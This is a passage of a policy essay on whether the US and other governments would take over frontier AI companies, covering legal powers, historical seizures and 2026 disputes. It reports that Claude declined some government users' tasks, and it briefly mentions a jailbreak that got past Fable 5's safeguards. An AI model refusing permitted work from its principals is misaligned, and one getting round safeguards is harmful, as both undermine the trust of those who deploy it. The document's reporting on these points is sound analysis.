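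IAPS showed these data to six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. It asked them to assume that someone in the United States builds an AI by 2035 that speeds up AI research tenfold, and to estimate the chance that a government-led project builds and acquires it. A project counted only if the government decided when development started and stopped, and received the finished model. The average estimate was 34%, with an average uncertainty range of 11% to 61%. On average, they gave 14% to a government-led consortium of laboratories, 9% to a voluntary contract with one company, 4% each to nationalisation partway through development and a project wholly inside a government laboratory, and 3% to legal compulsion.

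The 4% figure does not settle the doubter's case, because the question excluded government acquisition of a system that a company had already built. Three participants thought acquisition was more likely at that stage. But participants gave reasons against nationalisation that would still apply then, including public opposition and the risk that staff would resign. Neither the history nor the workshop gives a figure for the seizure of a finished AGI.

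### Do the conditions for a takeover hold for AI?

People who expect a takeover usually cite war, the government being the main buyer, or owners who can't cope. The table lists these conditions alongside what governments did. It leaves out atomic energy because there was no private industry to take over.

| Case | War | State the main buyer | Owners failing | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
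| British telegraphs, 1870 | No | No | No | Bought the companies |
| US railroads, 1917 | Yes | No | Partly | Took control for 26 months |
| US radio, 1917 | Yes | Yes | No | Took control for almost three years, bought many stations |
| US telephones, 1918 | Yes | No | No | Took control for a year |
| US aircraft, 1941–45 | Yes | Yes | No | Bought the product, paid for factories |
| US microchips, 1962 | Cold War | Yes | No | Bought the product |
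| US satellites, 1962 | Cold War | No | No | Set up a private company |
| Rolls-Royce, 1971 | Cold War | No | Yes | Bought the engine business |
| US AI companies, 2026 | No, but rivalry with China | No | No | Issued orders, signed a voluntary accord |

American takeovers are most closely associated with war. The Cold War seems to have had a weaker effect, at least where a private industry already existed. If rivalry with China resembles the Cold War, the cases of 1962 are better guides than those of 1917. An actual war with China would change this, perhaps within days, as entering the First World War did for radio.

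Being a company's main buyer seems to give a government more reason to leave the owners alone than to take over. The government could direct what aircraft and chip makers built through its purchases. It has less of this power over AI companies, which sell to businesses and the public worldwide. An official who wanted to change what AI companies build would have to rely more on commands and pressure, and might find ownership more tempting than it was with Boeing.

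The AI companies' owners are not failing, since investors are still paying for new data centres on an enormous scale, but this could change quickly. If the money ran out while the armed forces depended on a company's models, the US government would face roughly the choice that Britain faced over Rolls-Royce. Such a takeover would be a sign of bankruptcy, and little evidence either way on whether the company had AGI.

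The condition AI meets most clearly is having physical chokepoints. The state could occupy the data centres that train frontier models, just as it could occupy railway lines, radio stations and telephone exchanges. But aircraft factories were just as easy to occupy, so a chokepoint makes a takeover possible without making it likely. The government also needed people who knew how to run what it had taken. In 1917 it kept the railroad managers in their jobs, and it would need to keep the AI researchers too.

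Deciding how much to pay an AI company's owners would be harder than it was for the railroads or the telegraph. The formulas for both used past profits, which suits an established business with steady traffic. An AI company's value lies mostly in the profits investors expect later, so the railroad formula would give its shareholders a small fraction of what their shares were worth, and nothing if the company had been losing money.

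## How could a government take control of an AI company, and what form would it choose?

Congress passed a law specifically for the railroad takeover, which included the payment formula. It has passed no such law for AI companies, so a president who wanted to take one over in 2026 would have to rely on older statutes. Several of these let the government give a company orders, but very few let it take over the company.

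### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950 for the Korean War. Presidents have since used it for products ranging from missiles to baby formula (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). The law professor Dan Farber jokes in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (2026) that a truly socialist president would do well to read the Act carefully. Grabow calls it a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention in *The Defense Production Act* (2026).

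The act originally had seven parts, called titles, including one that let the government requisition property, which Congress allowed to lapse in 1953. The compulsory powers that remain are in Title I. A priority order puts the government ahead of other customers for something a company already sells, which for an AI company would mean first access to the same model that everyone else uses. The president can also force a company to accept a contract it is capable of fulfilling, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. Officials used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper in the Korean War. They have used it very little since, apart from redirecting medical supplies during the pandemic, so nobody knows how broadly the courts would let the government apply it. An AI company could easily afford the $10,000 fine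 for wilfully disobeying an order, but its executives would also risk a year in prison.

Lawyers disagree about whether an order can compel a company to supply something it doesn't make. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, notes that the federal emergency agencies think it can. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, thinks Congress would have had to say so clearly. The Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, under which judges are reluctant to find vast powers in vague wording, supports Baker. The regulations also let a company refuse an order for an item it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

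The government might want an existing model without the contract terms that forbid certain military uses, as the Pentagon did when it threatened Anthropic with the DPA in February 2026. It would argue that it is ordering the same product on new conditions, because the weights haven't changed. The company would reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the DPA's broad wording on allocation somewhat favours the government. The government's case would be weaker if it ordered the company to retrain the model without its safety training, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product.

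An unreleased AGI would be a harder case than either. The company has already built it but doesn't supply it to anyone, and not supplying an item is one of the permitted grounds for refusing an order. The government would presumably argue that a company in the business of selling AI models can't escape the act by not offering its best one for sale. No court has ruled on this.

The government might also use the DPA to claim the computing power that frontier training needs. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* points out that this could in effect ban such training outside a government project. The owners would keep their company but couldn't build its next model. Lawyers dispute whether a president could use the DPA this way, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

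The other surviving titles are milder. Title III lets the government offer loans, grants and purchase commitments. The president can waive most of the conditions, as Trump did for five parts of the energy industry in April 2026 (Mondaq's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department Of Energy Action* (2026)). Title VII lets officials demand information from companies. It also lets competitors cooperate under government supervision, with some protection from antitrust law. Trump used the cooperation provision for munitions makers in June 2026 (CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*). AI companies may well use it too if they pool their work "voluntarily", as Aschenbrenner predicted.

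Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress had done so at least 53 times by late 2025. It missed the deadline that autumn, and the powers lapsed for several weeks. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft for a stopgap spending law, moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). A president planning to control an AI company for years would therefore rely on powers that can lapse during a budget dispute.

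The Military Selective Service Act is less famous but comes closer to outright seizure. Under it, the president can place a compulsory order for articles the armed forces need. If the owner refuses to fill the order, the president can take possession of the plant and run it. But Congress must already have authorised the purchase, the owner must receive fair payment, and a court would have to accept that a data centre is a plant and an AI model is an article.

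### Export controls and emergency powers

The Commerce Department decides which goods, software and technology need a licence before they leave the country. In January 2025 it extended these controls to the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, although the Trump administration announced four months later that it would drop the rule. The department also controls chip exports. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a rule from November 2026 that requires licences for some shipments to foreign data centres serving China-based companies.

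An export control on a model's weights would keep them from foreign buyers, but the company could still use and sell the model at home. The control could also disrupt the company's own research, because when an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a colleague who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's country.

The president has broader economic powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. He must first declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes at least largely from abroad. He can then block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. He can confiscate property only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only from foreigners who had a part in the hostilities or the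 attack.

These powers work well against a company's foreign investors and customers, but poorly against an American company with American owners. They also complicate Bostrom's suggestion that an AGI company sell shares abroad to deter seizure, because the more foreign shareholders the company has, the more of its property a president can claim authority over.

### Secrecy orders and atomic information

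Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office lets defence agencies inspect patent applications that might affect national security. If an agency objects to publication, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, but the office can renew it indefinitely. Inventors can claim compensation, and those who disobey risk up to two years in prison. About 6,000 orders were in force in 2022, many of them on inventions the government had funded.

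This power best fits the idea of the government suppressing a discovery, but it covers only inventions that someone has applied to patent. A company can keep a new training method as a trade secret and never apply, as AI companies already do with most of their important methods.

Congress went much further for atomic information. Under the Atomic Energy Act, "restricted data" covers the design of nuclear weapons, the production of fissile material for them and the use of that material to produce energy. This information counts as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, unless the government declassifies it. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, although the author had no access to secrets. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so the Supreme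 Court never decided whether the rule is constitutional.

No such rule applies to AI research. If an AI model produced a nuclear bomb design, the design might be restricted data, but the method used to train the model would not be. If Congress passed an equivalent law for AGI, a company could lose the right to discuss its own work even if its ownership did not change. Such a law would be hard to enforce because much of the underlying research is already public.

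### What could stop a president

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. The DPA's title on requisitioning property was still in force, but the government had considered its procedure too slow.

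Courts now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He reasoned that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised his action, weaker when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it, which put Truman in the weakest position. A president who seized OpenAI without a statute would probably lose too, particularly since Congress chose to let the requisition title lapse.

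Losing in court might matter less to a government than it did in 1952. Truman had to return the steel mills after eight weeks, and the owners got back everything he had taken. In eight weeks, officials could easily copy an AI model's weights and learn how the company trained it. Even if a judge ordered them to delete the copies, they would still know the training methods.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use, normally at fair market value. In 1984 the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* that trade secrets can count as property, so the government would have to pay even if it only copied the company's model weights. Market value includes expected future profits, so a court would probably not accept a formula based on past earnings, like the one used for the railroads.

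Free speech is a less certain limit. If a company's choices in training a model are editorial choices, an order to retrain it might compel the company to express values it rejects. Rozenshtein calls the question unsettled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some algorithmic selection of content as protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. Even if courts accepted the argument, it wouldn't help a company that objected to selling a model unchanged.

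Congress could remove some of these obstacles by passing a law, though it couldn't abolish the duty to pay. The process was quick in 2008. Congress gave a new regulator power over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in July, and the regulator took control of both in September. Democrats won both chambers in the 2026 midterm elections, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), so from January 2027 Trump would need their votes to pass such a law.

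### Britain and China

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block, reverse or attach conditions to deals that threaten national security. AI is one of 17 sectors in which many buyers must notify the government beforehand. But ministers can act only when someone gains control or influence over a company or an asset, so they could not use the Act against a British laboratory that quietly built AGI without selling any shares or assets.

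Britain's Parliament can authorize a takeover much faster than Congress can. In April 2025, when the Chinese owner of British Steel seemed about to close the company's blast furnaces, Parliament met on a Saturday and that day passed a law letting ministers direct the company. No court can strike down such an act the way the US Supreme Court struck down President Truman's 1952 order seizing steel mills.

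The Chinese government can requisition civilian resources during a defence mobilisation. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also obliges companies and citizens to help with intelligence work and to keep what they learn about it secret. The state holds small stakes, often around 1%, in some internet companies, and these stakes come with a board seat. A Chinese developer that objected probably could not find a court to stop the Communist Party's leaders. The Chinese government therefore has even less need than the US government to take over a company openly.

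### What people have proposed

Under soft nationalisation, the government would leave the company in private hands and add controls as its fears grew. It might begin by requiring reports on large training runs, then place permanent inspectors in the laboratories, as it does at nuclear power plants. Later it could require a licence for each big training run, approve the company's customers, or appoint directors and executives. Full ownership would be a last resort. Sam Altman seems to want a mild version of this. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, he said that nationalisation didn't seem "super likely" but that a close partnership with governments was very important.

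The opposite extreme is a single government project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* takes no position on whether there should be one, but proposes ways to make it less dangerous. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or reject the training of each new model. Staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause. Researchers would report to the board at regular intervals, after any large increase in computing, and whenever a model showed any of the dangerous abilities on a list. For urgent warnings, the project could copy the system that carries intelligence alerts to the president, which cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to under one hour in its first year.

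A board like this would be a real check only if it could refuse the president. A president who had created the project to beat China would be under great pressure to overrule the board or replace its members with people who agreed with him.

Bostrom prefers to build on private ownership, in a model he calls open global investment. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments anywhere could buy their shares. Ordinary shares might carry one vote each, while shares with ten votes might go only to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI. Any one country might hold up to 20% of the company. The US government could still regulate the company, block its products and vet its staff, but would promise not to nationalise it or force foreigners to sell their shares. He says the present arrangement roughly resembles this model.

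Part of Bostrom's argument is about fairness. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. If they owned a national project in equal shares and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom puts the coefficient for share ownership worldwide at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, so private ownership is slightly more equal by this measure. The difference is small, though, and his figure is an estimate. An American with no savings would have a stake in the national project but none in the company.

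These proposals reflect a dispute over whether the West should have one AGI project or several. A single project would have no Western rival to beat, so its developers would have less reason to cut corners on safety, and the government would have fewer sites to protect from spies. But whoever ran it would face no competitor at home, and there might be no equally capable team to notice if its safety methods were wrong. The choice is partly separate from government control, because a government can regulate five companies without merging them.

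### The price

Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. According to Legal 500, the Pentagon requested $1.45 trillion for 2027, with $1.1 trillion in ordinary spending and $350 billion through a separate bill. At that valuation, buying OpenAI would cost nearly as much as the Pentagon's entire request for the year.

The government would have to borrow the money. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) put federal debt at over $40 trillion in September, against a legal limit of $41.1 trillion, which left at most $1.1 trillion for all new borrowing. The table assumes a 4% interest rate. Its last row also assumes that the government pays 30% above the valuation, as buyers of whole companies often do.

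| Purchase | Cost | Share of the defence request | Yearly interest | Fits under the debt limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of OpenAI | $140 billion | 10% | $5.6 billion | Yes |
| 50% | $700 billion | 48% | $28 billion | Yes, barring other borrowing |
| All of it | $1.4 trillion | 97% | $56 billion | No |
| All of it, with a 30% premium | $1.82 trillion | 126% | $73 billion | No |

The federal government could afford the interest, and the company's profits might eventually cover it. The purchase price is the political problem, because Congress would have to raise the debt limit to pay some of the richest investors in the country. The same $1.4 trillion could fund 14 years of a project on the scale of Apollo at its peak.

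The price of OpenAI would presumably rise far above $1.4 trillion if investors learned that it had AGI. A government that knew before they did would therefore have a financial reason to buy the company before any announcement. The former owners would surely sue once they found out that the company already had AGI when they sold it.

Ackerman would have the government pay essentially nothing. He describes the issue as one of sovereignty, which the people must win, and names the DPA as the means. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* argues more fully that a few billionaires control what they themselves compare to the atomic bomb, and that only the state has enough power to oppose them. But the DPA no longer lets the government requisition property, and the Fifth Amendment would require payment even if Congress restored that power. The government could take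 a company for almost nothing only if the Constitution were amended or the company's shares had already become worthless.

### What else ownership would cost

An AI company's staff can leave, and the government can't requisition them. The subtitle of *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, mentions "tacit knowledge", the unwritten know-how that people gain by doing the work. Without the researchers who have it, the government could run the model it had seized but might struggle to train a better one. Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign citizens, who normally can't get a security clearance. A classified project would have to exclude them or find a way around the rules, and some of those it excluded might go to work for rivals abroad.

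Even without government ownership, strict export controls or clearance requirements would keep out the same foreign researchers. Ownership would also eliminate the shares that persuade many employees to stay, and the government would find it hard to match their value with civil service salaries.

Adam Thierer argues in an essay for the R Street Institute that state control would slow progress and spread favouritism. Officials would have to decide which companies and methods deserved support, and companies would put their effort into pleasing officials. He cites Alfred Kahn, an economist whom President Carter put in charge of the agency that regulated airline routes and fares. Kahn found the agency so protective of the existing airlines that he helped to abolish it. Thierer also notes that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois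 open. A government with a stake in an AI company could put similar pressure on the company over its models' output.

These are good reasons not to nationalise an ordinary software company, but they are weaker for a technology that could decide a war. Few people want a competitive market in nuclear weapons, for example. Slower progress is also an advantage to anyone who thinks the companies are moving too fast to be safe. The steel example counts against small stakes as much as against full ownership, as Thierer intends. He prefers broad taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

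People on both sides worry about the concentration of power. Ackerman complains that outsiders can't tell whether the laboratories are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. He is right that the public can see very little, but an inspector could find out without the state owning the laboratories. Confiscation would also give the technology to the security agencies whose ties to the industry alarm him. Bostrom warns that AGI could make a coup easier by automating intelligence analysis, propaganda and policing. Citizens could use elections and courts against a government that owned the only AGI, if those still worked, but with a private owner they would at least have a separate government to appeal to.

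A national project's effect on the race with China is hard to predict. It might end the contest between American companies and leave more time for safety work. It might also convince Chinese leaders that the United States was seeking a decisive advantage, and lead them to speed up their own programme. Bostrom hopes that foreign governments with shares in the leading company would feel less need to race against it. That might work for Europe or Japan, but China probably wouldn't rely on shares that the US government could freeze.

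### The likeliest form

A government that recognised an AGI would probably start with contracts and demands for information, because it already has the power to make both. If the company resisted, the government could threaten a DPA order. The threat could work even though the order might not survive in court. Rozenshtein quotes Baker's remark that the mere availability of a power is sometimes enough to get a result "through consultation without invoking the law". The government would then turn to licensing training runs or taking a small stake with a veto, and would probably want a new law for either.

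Except in a war or after a crash, buying the company would cost the government more than a trillion dollars and add little to what it could get by giving orders. So even if the government knew that a company had AGI, the chance that it would choose an open takeover looks closer to the 0.3 in the earlier calculation than to the confident doubter's 0.9. The quieter methods require no purchase, and a company that agreed to them would have no reason to go to court, where the public might learn of the arrangement.

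## What have governments done to AI companies so far?

By early December 2026, no government was publicly known to have taken over a frontier developer. But the American government had barred one from defence work, made it switch off its two best models for 18 days, and pressed the board of the leading AI chip maker to reinstate its chief executive. These episodes are the best available evidence of how the American government treats AI companies that won't do what it wants.

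### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The Pentagon was already using the company's model, Claude, under a usage policy for government customers. In September it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the armed forces should make their own operational decisions, but thought current AI was too unreliable for weapons that fire without a human decision.

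In late February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a few days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act or to declare it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused, and pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was essential to national security and the second implied it was a danger. The threats weren't strictly contradictory, since an army can need a product and still distrust its maker, but they would have led to opposite results, with the Pentagon either forcing Anthropic to supply Claude or refusing to use it.

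The Pentagon chose to do without Claude, and the administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. On 4 March Hegseth notified the company that it was a supply-chain risk under two laws. No American business had received that label before, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The label barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and Anthropic says the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in business.

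The government wanted a private company's AI on terms the company had refused. A law arguably let it compel the company, but it didn't use that law or seize anything. One likely reason is that it had other suppliers. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours after talks broke down. If only one company had AGI, the government couldn't turn to a competitor, so this dispute is weaker evidence of what it would do in that case.

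The dispute also led executives to talk about nationalisation. Altman said in March 2026 that he had long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project, although he considered nationalisation unlikely on the current path. Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which sells data software to the armed forces and intelligence agencies, predicted that if technology companies both took away white-collar jobs and refused to help the military, the government would nationalise their technology. Both men had something to gain from a close relationship with the Pentagon, and neither claimed to know of a plan to nationalise. Karp's reasoning resembles Bostrom's point that mass unemployment would make an AGI company a tempting target.

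### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one, ruling that the Pentagon had violated the company's right to free speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other by two votes to one.

According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the appeals court based its reasoning on how Anthropic enforced its restrictions. The company had trained some of them into the model, and Claude had already declined tasks from government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas military operation. Judge Gregory Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" when needed. He rejected the retaliation claim because,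 in his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy.

In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress had written the law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

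Henderson's worry is relevant to control without ownership. If the ruling stands, officials can punish an AI company that refuses a contract, and they don't have to pass a law, compel it to supply anything or pay compensation. But the harm depends on how much the company relies on defence business. Two months after the designation, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider. It argued that the judges had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question. The full court had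 not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon can keep excluding Claude until the court rehears the case.

### Eighteen days without Fable

The second confrontation concerned Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. In April 2026 the company gave it to 12 American firms so they could repair their own systems, then to about 40 more. Officials later approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic then added about 50 others. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise, these included a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected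 of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before the next model came out.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of that next model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners, and the general public got Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. Two people close to Anthropic say officials knew about the model beforehand. One says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected. The other told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

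Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call he had scheduled with the White House about something else. Officials referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and they spoke the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

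By Anthropic's account, the government telephoned the company at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat". Anthropic argued and did not comply. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

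### Was the evidence any good?

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the threat. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It objected that no developer could release anything if one such finding were enough to recall a model with hundreds of millions of users.

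Amazon's report included one demonstration by Fable 5 of how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could reproduce this demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was far out of line with it, and nearly 80 security experts signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions.

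Officials gave a different account. One said the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they fell below the bar Mythos had set. Another called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Both sides may be partly right. Mythos could be far more dangerous than its rivals even if the Amazon demonstration did not show it, and the security agencies already distrusted Anthropic over who had access.

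The legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick cited a rule on military-intelligence users from listed countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners. American export law covers the release of technology to foreigners, but someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". On 18 June, members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick about his use of the law, and a lawsuit followed on 23 June. The legal doubts did not delay the order, because Anthropic obeyed it within hours.

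### The terms of the truce

The government first relaxed the controls on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It fully lifted them on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests from ordinary customers than before.

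In return for the lifting, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, it also offered officials early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they could test the model and its safeguards before a broad release. It promised to provide staff to work alongside the government's testers, a large allocation of computing power for government research, and quick warning of serious jailbreaks.

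Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), points out that his letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. The exact terms of the commitments remain undisclosed, so outsiders can't tell how much say the government obtained over the next model.

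Other companies seem to have learned from this. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Although an executive order of 2 June had expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models, one person familiar with the Fable affair described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". That description is reasonable if companies believe they will lose their best product by refusing such requests.

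### Buying a share

The federal government has also taken stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the institute, says it did so without approval from Congress. Most of the money went into the chip maker Intel.

In August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign over past ties to China. Days later he announced that the government would receive 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion, which came from federal support already awarded to Intel but not yet paid. Board papers since made public through a shareholder lawsuit suggest that Intel had little choice. According to *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026), a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking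 that this is a negotiation". The papers also recorded advice that "rejection will have consequences". They are Intel's version of what the lawyer said, and the full meeting notes remain sealed at the company's request.

Despite that pressure, the government got very little formal control over Intel. Intel described the holding as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. A similar stake in an AI company would not entitle officials to know what its newest model could do. The Intel stake has been a good investment, though, and was worth $36 billion by April 2026.

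AI developers have discussed giving the public a share as well. In July 2026, Altman reportedly discussed offering the government 5% of OpenAI, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. He suggested that other leading AI companies put similar stakes into a government-run fund, so that the public could share in the gains. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI sought in September, 5% would be worth $70 billion. If the companies donated the shares, the government would pay nothing. But a fund set up to share profits might have no influence over what the companies build.

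Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public stake of 50%. With ordinary voting shares, a holder of half a company can block any decision that needs a majority, so this would be much closer to nationalisation than anything the government did with Intel.

The US government may take a stake in Nvidia next. Trump said in November 2026 that he had thought about it and that it was "probably not too late". White House officials told the news site Semafor that people should take his comments seriously, but Trump had not raised the idea with Nvidia by the start of December. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* notes that it is unclear how the government would get a stake, since Nvidia has no federal grants like Intel's to convert into shares.

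In November 2026, President Trump influenced who would run Nvidia without using a statute and without the government owning any of the company. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November during a scandal over his personal relationships, and on 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. Trump and Vice President JD Vance then pressed the directors, who reinstated Huang by 23 November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Choosing who runs a company is normally the main power that comes with owning it, but the government's shares in Intel don't give it that power.

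### Promises, a task force and new bills

On 29 September, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, Trump hosted the heads of the leading AI companies and announced a safety accord under which the companies agreed to police themselves. He called its principles "morally binding", but no court can enforce them.

He created the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force, on 4 October. An executive order of 29 September had adopted "super intelligence" as the administration's term for all AI, so the name does not mean that officials think anyone has built superintelligence. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, and his deputies include the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the Federal Trade Commission. The White House formally established the group for 120 days at its first meeting on 15 October, according to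 CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Its recommendations are therefore due by about mid-February 2027.

One question for the task force is whether the law should require AI companies to report breaches, hacking incidents and jailbreaks. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports an interview in which Clayton said he wants the government to be "the cop on the beat". He also wants candid talks with the companies so that the government stays informed without holding them back. He doesn't sound like an official preparing a seizure. He also doesn't sound as if he already receives all the information he needs, although he would be unlikely to discuss a secret arrangement on television.

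Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, complain that a task force cannot replace enforceable rules. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues, summarising Politico, report that the new version would require companies to disclose recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, and to submit to audits of it. A business leaders' group called Leadership Now Project wants the government to have authority to halt the release of catastrophically risky models. Neither proposal would change who owns the companies.

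A bill to ban superintelligence includes a forfeiture clause, which makes it the proposal closest to what the doubter has in mind. Forfeiture generally means that the state takes property because it is connected with an offence, usually without compensation. But the clause would punish a developer for building something illegal, which would give the developer a strong new reason to hide it.

### China and India

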